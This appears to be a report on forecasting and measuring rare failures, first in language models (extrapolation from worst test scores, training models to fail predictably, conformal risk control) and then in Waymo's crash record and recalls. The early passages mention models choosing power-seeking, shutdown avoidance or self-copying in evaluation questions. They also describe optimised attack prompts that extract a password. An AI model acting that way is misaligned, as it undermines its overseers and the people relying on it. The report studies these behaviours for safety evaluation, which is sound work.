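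Forecasts that are too low matter most for safety. The line fitted to the top ten scores underestimated the worst case 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, did so 72% of the time. The bell curve mostly reflects ordinary prompts, which are a poor guide to extreme ones. The gap was larger for forecasts of the share of prompts above a threshold, where the line was typically off by a factor of about six and the bell curve by a factor of several thousand.

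One particular sentence is a narrow measure of harm, since a model can give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers therefore sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and checked them for a telltale keyword. Their forecasts for the worst prompt were off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with a factor of three if they assumed that no deployment prompt would be worse than the worst test prompt. In the cases where some deployment prompt drew out the keyword more than half the time but no test prompt did, the method predicted this 75% of the time. In the rest, a developer would have had a false sense of security.

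The researchers also used the method to forecast misaligned actions. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a company writes for its chatbot, and asked multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. The errors were larger, at 0.14 and 0.18 respectively, when no system prompt in the test had pushed that probability above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. Multiple-choice answers may also poorly predict what a model does when it can act freely.

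None of these deployments was more than about a thousand times larger than the test, because the researchers had to measure the actual outcomes to check their forecasts. They think the method would work for billions of prompts by extending the same line further, but nobody has checked this.

### Why the forecast is too high or too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out where the errors come from. Their result is

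forecast − actual worst score ≈ T + C − G,

where T is noise from the ranking of the test prompts, C comes from curvature in the tail, and G appears when the test has missed a rare kind of prompt.

The ranking noise has the same distribution for every model, up to a scale factor, and it usually pushes the forecast up. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the method treats the highest score as a 1-in-1,000 event and the tenth highest as 1 in 100. On a logarithmic average, however, the highest score is about a 1-in-1,780 event and the tenth highest about 1 in 105. The method therefore assumes that rarity increases tenfold between the two scores when the increase is nearly seventeenfold, so the line it extends rises too steeply. If the tail is perfectly straight, a forecast made from 1,000 prompts for a deployment of 100,000 is on average about right for a deployment four to five times as large.

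This probably explains why Jones and colleagues' method underestimated the worst case in only 34% of forecasts, when an unbiased method would do so in about half. The bias also grows with the length of the extrapolation, as Jones and colleagues had noticed in practice. Other ways of assigning ranks remove the bias on average, but not the noise. A developer might prefer to keep the bias as a safety margin, but Schwarzer and Niekum object that a margin is unreliable if its size depends on the length of the extrapolation and the shape of the tail. They would rather make an accurate forecast and add a deliberate margin.

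Curvature makes the forecast too high if extreme scores thin out faster than the line assumes, and too low if they thin out more slowly.

The serious problem is a kind of prompt that the test misses entirely. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 uses a trick that reliably makes the model fail. A test of 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of containing no such prompt (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.905), while a deployment of 100,000 contains about ten. The fitted line then describes only the ordinary prompts, so its forecast can be completely wrong even if the line is perfectly straight. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. The comparison also illustrates the failure, because many lakes in summer have a layer where the temperature drops suddenly,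 and measurements taken above that layer don't reveal the drop.

A somewhat larger test doesn't solve this. A test of about 30,000 prompts would have a 95% chance of including the trick at least once, but a single prompt with the trick among the ten points would mostly make the line unstable. The test would need roughly 100,000 prompts for the ten highest scores to all come from prompts with the trick, and that is as many as the deployment it is meant to predict.

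Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and scored each one by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast understated the risk for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

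There is no standard correction for real conversations either. The researchers simulated forecasts on WildChat with several risk scores, always for a deployment ten times as large as the test. With tests of 5,000 prompts, the forecasts of reply length and toxicity were too high on average. One likely reason is that these scores have a maximum, which straight-line forecasts do not account for. For the offensive-word score, the average forecast was much too low with tests of 1,000 prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. A developer who measured the error with 1,000 prompts and applied that correction to a larger test would have raised a forecast that was already too high on average.

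These forecasts assume that the test prompts come from the same source as the real ones. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sources can look almost identical by common statistical measures and still differ by any amount at the extreme end, because a change affecting two prompts in 100,000 barely moves the measures. A developer who can justify a limit on the change can allow for it in the forecast. For example, if prompts scoring above every high threshold are at most five times as common in use as in the test, forecasting for five times as many prompts covers the difference, though the method's usual errors remain.

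### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. If a model's behaviour on common prompts gives no information about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecast from common prompts can succeed, but training can change how the two relate.

At each step, they split a large set of prompts at random into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast the deployment set's highest scores from the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the error. This training could make the model more predictable by making it worse. In one trial without a safeguard against this, the forecast improved while the highest probability of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method therefore allows only adjustments that would lower a prompt's risk score.

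They tried this on a game in which the model must never reveal a password. Most of the attacks followed ordinary templates, but 0.32% used text optimised to break the model and were much stronger. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these stronger attacks, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. With Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, the training cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, or the error itself by a factor of about eight. Ordinary safety training on the same prompts cut the squared error by a factor of less than six. In a simulated maze with rare traps, ordinary training improved the forecast just as much, until the researchers added a statistical correction to both.

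The password result is less useful than the factor of 60 makes it look, because both kinds of training also lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude. When a leak is that unlikely, an accurate forecast hardly matters. A gentler version of the training, which keeps the model close to its original behaviour, tests the idea better. It cut the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in a harder password game and 3.2 on the toxic WildChat prompts, so the errors roughly halved. The forecast improved for 33 of 40 sets of WildChat prompts not used in training.

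Training a model against a measurement can make that measurement unreliable. The risk score in the password game depends only on the first token of the reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later. The researchers checked 8,064 longer replies from a 4-billion-parameter version. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained model in none. In early runs on the toxic prompts, though, the training ruined the model's replies, and the researchers had to change how they protected its normal behaviour.

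The largest model trained had 8 billion parameters. The training also needs prompt sets as large as the deployment it imitates, so it makes most sense for a developer who will later need many forecasts from small tests. It prepares the model only for the kinds of surprise included in the training. When the test prompts came only from the mildest type of attack, the squared error of the untrained model's forecast more than quadrupled. Training with the same mismatch fixed this but required examples of the stronger attacks.

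### Working towards the tail by simulation

Better measurements of individual prompts could make the line more accurate. Angell and colleagues used their importance-sampling estimates in a forecast of this type, with 30% of their 7,725 reworded questions predicting the worst risk among the rest. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes using its own probability estimates in such forecasts.

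*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses a search instead of the line. The search starts from a random set of prompts, keeps the fraction with the worst answers, generates variations of those prompts whose answers are at least as bad, and repeats until enough answers pass a chosen threshold. If every round keeps the worst tenth, and after three rounds a fifth of the answers pass, the estimated probability of passing the threshold is 0.1³ × 0.2, or one in 5,000. A few hundred answers are enough for this estimate, and the method needs only the model's text. The paper applies it to twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to estimate how often a prompt causes an extremely long answer.

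Their prompts are strings of tokens generated from random numbers, so the results allow comparisons between models but do not estimate how often real users will see the problem. According to Eshra and colleagues, OpenAI's deployment simulation uses realistic prompts but loses precision once an event is rare enough. A stepwise search can also miss an isolated trick if no series of gradually worse prompts leads to it. Another reason Schwarzer and Niekum prefer extrapolation is that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even in a test.

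### Guaranteeing an average instead

Conformal risk control requires no assumption about the tail's shape because it limits only the average rate of failure and gives no guarantee for the worst prompt. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s, from limiting the chance of a wrong prediction to limiting other measures of loss.

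The method needs a dial that makes the system more cautious. Take a chatbot with a filter that blocks suspicious answers, and let λ be the filter's strictness. The loss L is 1 if a harmful answer gets through and 0 otherwise, and a stricter filter must never increase it. The developer runs n calibration prompts and chooses the smallest λ for which

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the highest acceptable failure rate. The extra 1 counts the next, unseen prompt as if it were a failure. With 999 calibration prompts and a limit of 1%, the filter may let through at most nine harmful answers. The expected failure rate on the next prompt is then at most 1%, whatever the distribution of prompts and however the model works.

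Developers can apply this to many types of error. *CARE* (2026) uses it to limit invented statements in medical summaries, and *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) uses it to keep a language model's score on a safety measure within bounds while balancing other goals. A poor filter may have to block many harmless answers to meet the guaranteed limit.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee from conformal risk control is an average over possible sets of calibration data as well as new prompts. A developer whose calibration prompts happen to produce unusually few failures can therefore end up with a filter that fails more than 1% of the time. The rule of three limits the chance of being misled in this way to 5%, but it requires more data. To support a claim that the failure rate is at most one in 100,000, conformal risk control needs 99,999 prompts without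 a failure, and the rule of three needs about 300,000. Neither method can support that claim with 1,000 prompts. Jones and colleagues' method can produce an estimate from 1,000, but only by assuming that the trend seen in the test continues at larger scales.

The trick that appears in one prompt in 10,000 can ruin the forecast of the worst prompt, but it doesn't break the conformal guarantee, because even if it always works, it adds only 0.01 percentage points to the average failure rate. A 1% limit on that rate would still be inadequate if each of the ten successes in 100,000 prompts were a catastrophe. Conformal risk control suits errors that are tolerable one at a time, such as a mistake in a summary that a doctor will check. For a failure that must not happen even once, a developer needs to forecast the worst case and accept the assumptions this requires.

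Both methods need the prompts in use to resemble those in the test. The conformal guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the new prompt could just as well have been any of the calibration prompts. If users share the trick online and its frequency rises from one in 10,000 to one in 50, it alone can push the failure rate to 2%. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the method to data that drift or change suddenly, and in its simulations the risk stayed within the required limit in both situations. The extended method cannot cover situations missing from the old data, such as the school buses and closed freeways that caused trouble for the driverless-car company Waymo. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to forecast after release, using real prompts in place of the test set. A developer could track the highest elicitation probabilities as they rise and estimate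 how much longer the system can run before one becomes dangerous.

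## Waymo's crash record

Waymo's taxis have driven far enough for researchers to count their serious crashes instead of forecasting them. By the end of June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its safety data page, Waymo compares its crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury, 82% fewer that set off an airbag, and 82% fewer with any reported injury. Few if any other AI systems in public use have statistical safety evidence this strong.

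The crash counts can be calculated from the percentages and differences on the page. It reports 55 fewer serious crashes, a reduction of 94.82%, which means human drivers would have had about 58 and Waymo had 3.

| Type of crash | Human drivers (estimate) | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious or fatal injury | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
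| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The intervals allow for chance in Waymo's counts. If crashes happen independently and at a steady average rate, the number over a given distance follows a Poisson distribution, in which a count of k has the probability

e^(−μ) μ^k / k!

where μ is the average count. A count of 3 fits many values of μ. If μ were 8.77, there would be only a 2.5% chance of a count as low as 3, and if it were 0.62, only a 2.5% chance of a count as high as 3. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from 0.62 to 8.77 crashes, or from 1% to 15% of the human figure. That is a wide range, but for Waymo to be no better than human drivers even at the upper end, the estimate of 58 would have to be nearly seven times too high. Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation for the difference, and the main doubt is whether 58 is the right number.

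The reduction Waymo reports has also risen, to 92% after 170 million miles in March 2026 and 94% after 220 million in June. All three percentages are consistent with a count of three serious crashes over a growing distance, so the rise doesn't show that the cars have become safer. At the earlier rate, there was a 17% chance of driving another 100 million miles without a serious crash. Figures for single cities are even weaker evidence. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, but human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.9 over the same distance, and would have a 15% chance of having none.

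### The three serious crashes

The city figures imply two serious crashes in San Francisco and one in the Phoenix area, which matches three crashes reported in the news. In October 2024, a vehicle in San Francisco crossed the double yellow line and pushed an SUV into a Waymo waiting at a red light, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. In January 2025, a speeding vehicle in the same city hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed a passenger in one of the other cars, Shaban reported for NBC Bay Area.

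The third was in Tempe, near Phoenix, in September 2025. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025) quotes the company's account that a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning right and yielding to a pedestrian. Less than a second later, another vehicle struck the motorcyclist, who died. The driver of that vehicle fled. On these accounts, other people's driving caused all three crashes, but Waymo includes them because it counts crashes regardless of fault.

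The count could still rise. Waymo classes a crash as serious only once a police report confirms a death or an incapacitating injury, and marks the case as unknown until it obtains the report. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a federal filing about a collision in Scottsdale, also near Phoenix, in June 2026. An SUV travelling at high speed hit a Waymo stopped at a red light, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. Waymo's March figures already implied one serious crash in the Phoenix area, and its June figures still imply only one, so this crash is probably not in the count. Adding it would change the reduction to 93%, with an interval from 82% to 98%.

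### How Waymo builds the benchmark

Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police crash records and official estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. It then weights each part of a city by how much Waymo cars drive there, because crash rates are generally higher in dense areas.

The benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each has crashed once in 100 miles. A Waymo that drives 100 miles and then hits someone else's car has the same record as each of them, but a benchmark of one crash per 200 miles would make it look twice as dangerous.

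Human drivers also leave many crashes unreported, whereas federal rules require Waymo to report every crash with an alleged injury. For the any-injury comparison, Waymo therefore assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are not reported to the police, which raises the benchmark by nearly half. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The benchmarks for serious injuries and airbag deployments have no such adjustment, which if anything makes them harder for Waymo to beat.

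The weighting by location matters more than the adjustment for unreported crashes. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found a rate of only 1.27 for human drivers in the wider San Francisco urban area. It used police reports from 2022 to 2024 without either adjustment. Unreported crashes account for a factor of about 1.5 in the gap between the two figures, and much of the rest presumably comes from the weighting towards dense streets. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is 90% below its benchmark, but would be 47% below the IIHS figure.

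That comparison would be unfair to Waymo, since its 0.67 includes minor alleged injuries that few people would report. To correct for this, the IIHS researchers read the federal reports on 977 incidents involving driverless cars from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police after each crash. Counting only those crashes, Waymo's driverless cars had 0.31 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, 76% below the human rate. Across four cities and 50 million miles, their rate was 81% lower than the human rate for injury crashes and 68% lower for all crashes.

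The two methods treat unreported crashes and location very differently, yet both show a large reduction, which is better evidence for it than a narrower interval from either method would be. Their detailed results differ more. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, although the Austin figure is based on two crashes.

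### The 275 million miles

Deaths are much rarer than serious injuries. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. They started from the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could demonstrate its cars' safety by test-driving them before release.

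Waymo's fleet now drives about 4 million miles a week, enough to cover the RAND distance of 275 million miles in about 16 months. At that pace, its total passed that distance in July 2026. Waymo drove most of those miles after it began carrying the public without a driver, so Kalra and Paddock were right that the evidence would not be available before then.

Two people died in crashes during these miles, one in San Francisco and one in Tempe. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports another death in Dallas in August 2026, after a car struck a man and he then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane. That death happened after the period the published data covers and outside the five cities. Two deaths in 271.3 million miles is a rate of 0.74 per 100 million miles, which is below the human rate of 1.09, but the 95% upper bound is 2.3. Each death increases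 the number of miles needed to show that the rate is no higher than 1.09.

| Deaths during the miles driven | Miles needed |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

If deaths continued at 0.74 per 100 million miles, Waymo would need about 2.5 billion miles.

The figure of 1.09 is an imperfect comparison because it counts deaths per mile on all American roads, whereas Waymo's record counts its cars' involvements in fatal crashes on city streets. A collision between two cars that kills one person is one death but two involvements. The IIHS data provide a closer comparison. On non-freeway roads in Waymo's areas, human drivers had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate Waymo would have had six by June 2026, but it had two. A fleet with the human rate would have two or fewer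 6.3% of the time, so the result just misses the usual 5% standard. Waymo would have met that standard with only two fatal crashes in about 286 million miles.

Depending on the benchmark, Waymo is either very close to showing that its cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, or about 300 million miles short. The company says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

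The Waymo was not to blame for either death, but a fair comparison could leave them out only if it also removed similar deaths from the human totals, which include drivers whom somebody else hit at a red light. Leaving out only the Waymo deaths would lower the upper bound to 1.10, almost exactly the RAND target. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results suggest that the cars would prevent many deaths, but they depend on the simulation correctly predicting what everybody else would have done.

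### Objections to the comparison

The average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or half asleep. Teoh and colleagues warn that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a driverless car "safe". Nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive drivers cover, so Waymo cannot calculate their crash rate directly. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, alcohol, distraction and fatigue play a part in at most 53.5% of fatal crashes. As a rough check, removing the same share of the benchmark's 58 serious crashes would leave 27, and Waymo's 3 would still be 89% fewer.

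Waymo's cars are also newer than most. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, covering 25 million miles, compared insurance claims for Waymo's cars with those for recent models and for all cars. Injury claims were 90% lower than for recent models and 92% lower than for all cars, so the age of the cars makes little difference to the result.

Some Waymos crash with nobody inside to be hurt, which inflates the reduction in injuries. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymos in reportable crashes had no occupants, and those crashes were less likely to injure anyone. But empty cars can't explain most of the reduction, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes in which airbags deployed fell by the same 82%.

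The objection about roads is harder to answer. Quartz relays the criticism that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Restricting the benchmark to similar streets makes the comparison fair, but the result then applies only to such streets. The figures exclude freeways, and none of the five cities gets much snow. The benchmark also does not adjust for time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night. Of Waymo's reportable crashes, 41% happened in the dark, against 27% for human drivers. This may be because the taxis drive more at night, in which case the benchmark is too low and understates their advantage, or because they crash at a higher rate at night, which the average would hide.

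Most of the data come from Waymo itself. The company must by law report its crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which can investigate gaps, and anyone can download the list of crashes behind the figures. Waymo reports its mileage voluntarily, and no other operator publishes enough mileage data for a comparison like this. Even the IIHS study had to rely on Waymo's mileage and crash descriptions, some of which were partly redacted. Hiding an injury crash from the police, an insurer and the other driver would be difficult, so large omissions seem unlikely. But a regulator could easily remove much of the doubt by requiring mileage reports by month and place, as Teoh and colleagues recommend. IIHS's president, David Harkey, accepts in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

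### Whether old miles count for new software

Several versions of Waymo's software drove the 271.3 million miles. The company pools them because splitting them would leave too few crashes to compare, and it notes that studies of automatic braking pool systems from several manufacturers. Pooling is a reasonable way to measure the fleet's record so far. But the safety of next month's cars depends on the software they will run, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts test results as support for a reliability claim only if they come from the version the claim covers. Outsiders could sort some of the crashes by version. For example, the federal report on the Tempe crash, in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, lists the software as the fifth generation, version 10. But outsiders could not calculate a crash rate for that version, because Waymo publishes its mileage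 by place, not by software version.

Starting from zero after every update would waste a lot of evidence, and conservative Bayesian inference is a way to keep some of it. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify one for a new car. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask the assessor only for partial beliefs, such as 90% confidence that the car meets its design goal. They then use the prior least favourable to the car among those that fit these beliefs.

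Let θ be the confidence that the failure rate is no higher than the goal ε, and let p be the higher rate that the assessor wants to rule out. After n miles without a failure, the least favourable prior puts θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p, where a bad car is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. The confidence that the true rate is below p is then

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

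The human death rate is 1.09 per 100 million miles. If the goal is a car 100 times safer, an assessor who is 90% confident beforehand that the car meets this goal needs 69 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence that it is no worse than human drivers. An assessor who is only 10% confident beforehand needs 476 million. The RAND figure is 275 million, so good evidence from design and simulation can replace about three quarters of that driving.

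The two deaths in Waymo's record reverse this advantage. The assessor who was 90% confident would now need about 3 billion miles, five times as many as in the standard calculation. The method uses the worst case consistent with the assessor's optimistic belief, which is now that a good car would have the lowest failure rate the assessor thinks possible, here one in 10¹⁵ miles. Such a car would almost never be in two fatal crashes, so the deaths count as strong evidence that the car is bad. The sensible response is to question the prior, because a hundredfold reduction in fatal involvements was never realistic. No software can stop a speeding driver from hitting a stationary taxi. In Waymo's own figures, injury crashes at intersections fell by 96%, but front-to-rear collisions fell by only 48%.

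Zhao and colleagues extend the method to software updates by adding the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven the required 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no miles of its own. At 99% confidence it needs 19 million more. At 80% it needs 170 million, which is more than the old version needed, because the assessor started with 90% confidence that the old version met the design goal but is only 80% confident that the new one is no worse than the old.

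Past a certain point, more crash-free miles with the old version weaken the case that the new one is safe. They make it more likely that the old version was exceptionally good, and in the least favourable scenario the new one is not. The same arithmetic applies when the same software is used in a new city.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much old evidence is worth in a milder case, in which an unchanged car goes from winter to summer driving. In its example, the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, and 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure are worth about 120 summer ones. The benefit levels off as the car completes more winter scenarios. The assessor's beliefs are invented, and different beliefs would give different numbers. Old miles count for something between nothing and their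 full value, depending on how well the developer can justify the claim that the new conditions are no more dangerous.

Justifying that requires more detail than a crash total. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a safety monitor that must decide when to intervene. A log that records only "failure" does not show whether the monitor braked for nothing or missed a real danger. They found that such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. An update could likewise reduce one kind of crash and increase another without changing the total.

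The record therefore shows that, up to June 2026, Waymo's fleet had far fewer injury crashes per mile than the average human driver on the surface streets of five American metropolitan areas, with all software versions combined. It does not show that the next version will be as safe, or that the cars are safe on freeways or in snow. It also does not rule out a specific flaw too rare to affect the averages, and Waymo had to recall its software over a problem with school buses during the period the record covers. Waymo decides whether a release is safe enough before deploying it, using a safety case rather than the crash statistics.

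Crash counts can still reveal a bad update after its release, if it increases crashes enough. Waymo's fleet drives 4 million miles a week and has about 2.7 injury crashes in that time. If an update doubled that rate, about a month of data would usually be enough to notice. If an update doubled the rate of serious crashes, from one every 23 weeks to one every 11, the change would take about four years to detect, and Waymo would have replaced the software long before then.

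## Waymo's recalls for school buses and closed freeways

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. They hit nobody, so these failures do not appear in the crash record. Texas, like other American states, requires drivers to stay stopped while a school bus shows its stop signals. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the school district in Austin documented 19 violations and public schools in Atlanta recorded six more. In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

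### Why the cars drove past

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which it filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, on 10 December 2025. The cars already had a feature that kept them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. On 20 August, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classed a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drove the car on to get out of the way.

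The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then kept going. Waymo's monitoring detected this, and in October its engineers found the cause while investigating a rise in such events. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after the press reported that a Waymo had driven around a bus as students were getting off. Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall a few weeks later. By then it knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour.

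Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin district counted five more violations in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of those cars may not yet have received the update, but that cannot explain later cases. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall has solved the problem, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the filing, in which NHTSA says that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed, and it has kept the total counts confidential.

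### Closed freeway lanes and a hidden police officer

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 cases from the following spring in which its cars drove into roadworks. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs marking a ramp as closed. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding another hazard. Waymo suspended freeway driving, changed the software to address both problems, and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

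*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that eight more cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Another Waymo tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped using freeways in its other markets too.

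On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls. One concerns closed lanes and still has no software remedy. The other concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo following an officer's directions had a collision after something briefly hid the officer.

| Recall filed | Problem | Vehicles | Remedy |
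| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | Driving on while a school bus is still stopped | 3,067 | Software, installed by 17 November 2025 |
| June 2026 | Driving into freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Software, installed by 29 June 2026 |
| November 2026 | Driving in closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving until a fix is ready |
| November 2026 | Failing to obey hand signals | 4,488 | Software, installed by 6 November 2026 |

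Waymo issued another recall in May 2026 over how its cars responded to flooded roads. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road could slow down but not stop when it detected a flooded lane it might not be able to cross.

### How a rare situation disappears in an average

When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, it also said that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, as Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports. A fleet can have both a very good average and a serious flaw, because the average is a sum over situations:

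R = Σ wₛ rₛ.

Here R is the overall failure rate, wₛ is the share of driving situations of type s, and rₛ is the failure rate in those situations. A rare type of situation adds little to R even if the cars often fail in it.

Suppose a fleet fails in 1 of every 100,000 ordinary situations, at 1% of stopped school buses and at 10% of closed freeway lanes. These numbers and those in the table are invented. During the summer holidays, when the fleet drives only on city streets, it fails 10 times per million situations. The table adds one change at a time while the software stays the same.

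| Change | School buses per million situations | Closed freeway lanes per million situations | Failures per million situations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summer, city streets only | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Start of term | 100 | 0 | 11 |
| A new city with more school buses | 500 | 0 | 15 |
| Freeway service | 500 | 100 | 25 |

When the school term starts, the average failure rate rises by a tenth, although the cars are a thousand times as likely to fail at a school bus as elsewhere. An analyst with only the total could easily mistake the increase from 10 to 11 for chance. By the last row, the failure rate has more than doubled, and the analyst might wrongly look for a fault in the latest software update.

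The sum also weights every failure equally. Measuring harm requires a third factor in each term, the average harm of a failure in that situation, which could be very large when a car passes a bus full of children. Waymo's crash comparison excludes freeways, so even a crash in a closed freeway lane would not affect it.

### What reweighting can correct

A developer who knows the failure rate in each situation can predict the average for a new mix of situations by weighting each rate by that situation's new share. With term-time data from the first city, the developer would calculate 10 + 500 × 1% = 15 failures per million for the second. This is equivalent to giving each school-bus result from the first city a weight of 500/100, or 5, much as importance sampling reweights a language model's answers. The calculation requires a count of how often each situation occurs in the second city, but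 no new driving.

But the weight also magnifies the uncertainty. A million situations in the first city include only 100 school buses, and with a 1% failure rate, the cars fail at about one of them. One failure in 100 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.03% to 5.4%, which means 0.1 to 27 bus failures per million situations in the new city. The developer needs many more encounters with buses to predict these failures well.

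Reweighting fails for a situation that the tests did not contain. With no closed lanes in the data, the weight would be 100/0, which is undefined, and the failure rate in closed lanes could be anything from zero to 100%. If the developer knows that freeway service will bring 100 closed lanes per million situations, the total must be between 15 and 115 failures per million. This range can be useful when the new situation is very rare. A developer who has not thought of the situation cannot calculate the range. Gansch and Adee call this kind of ignorance ontological uncertainty.

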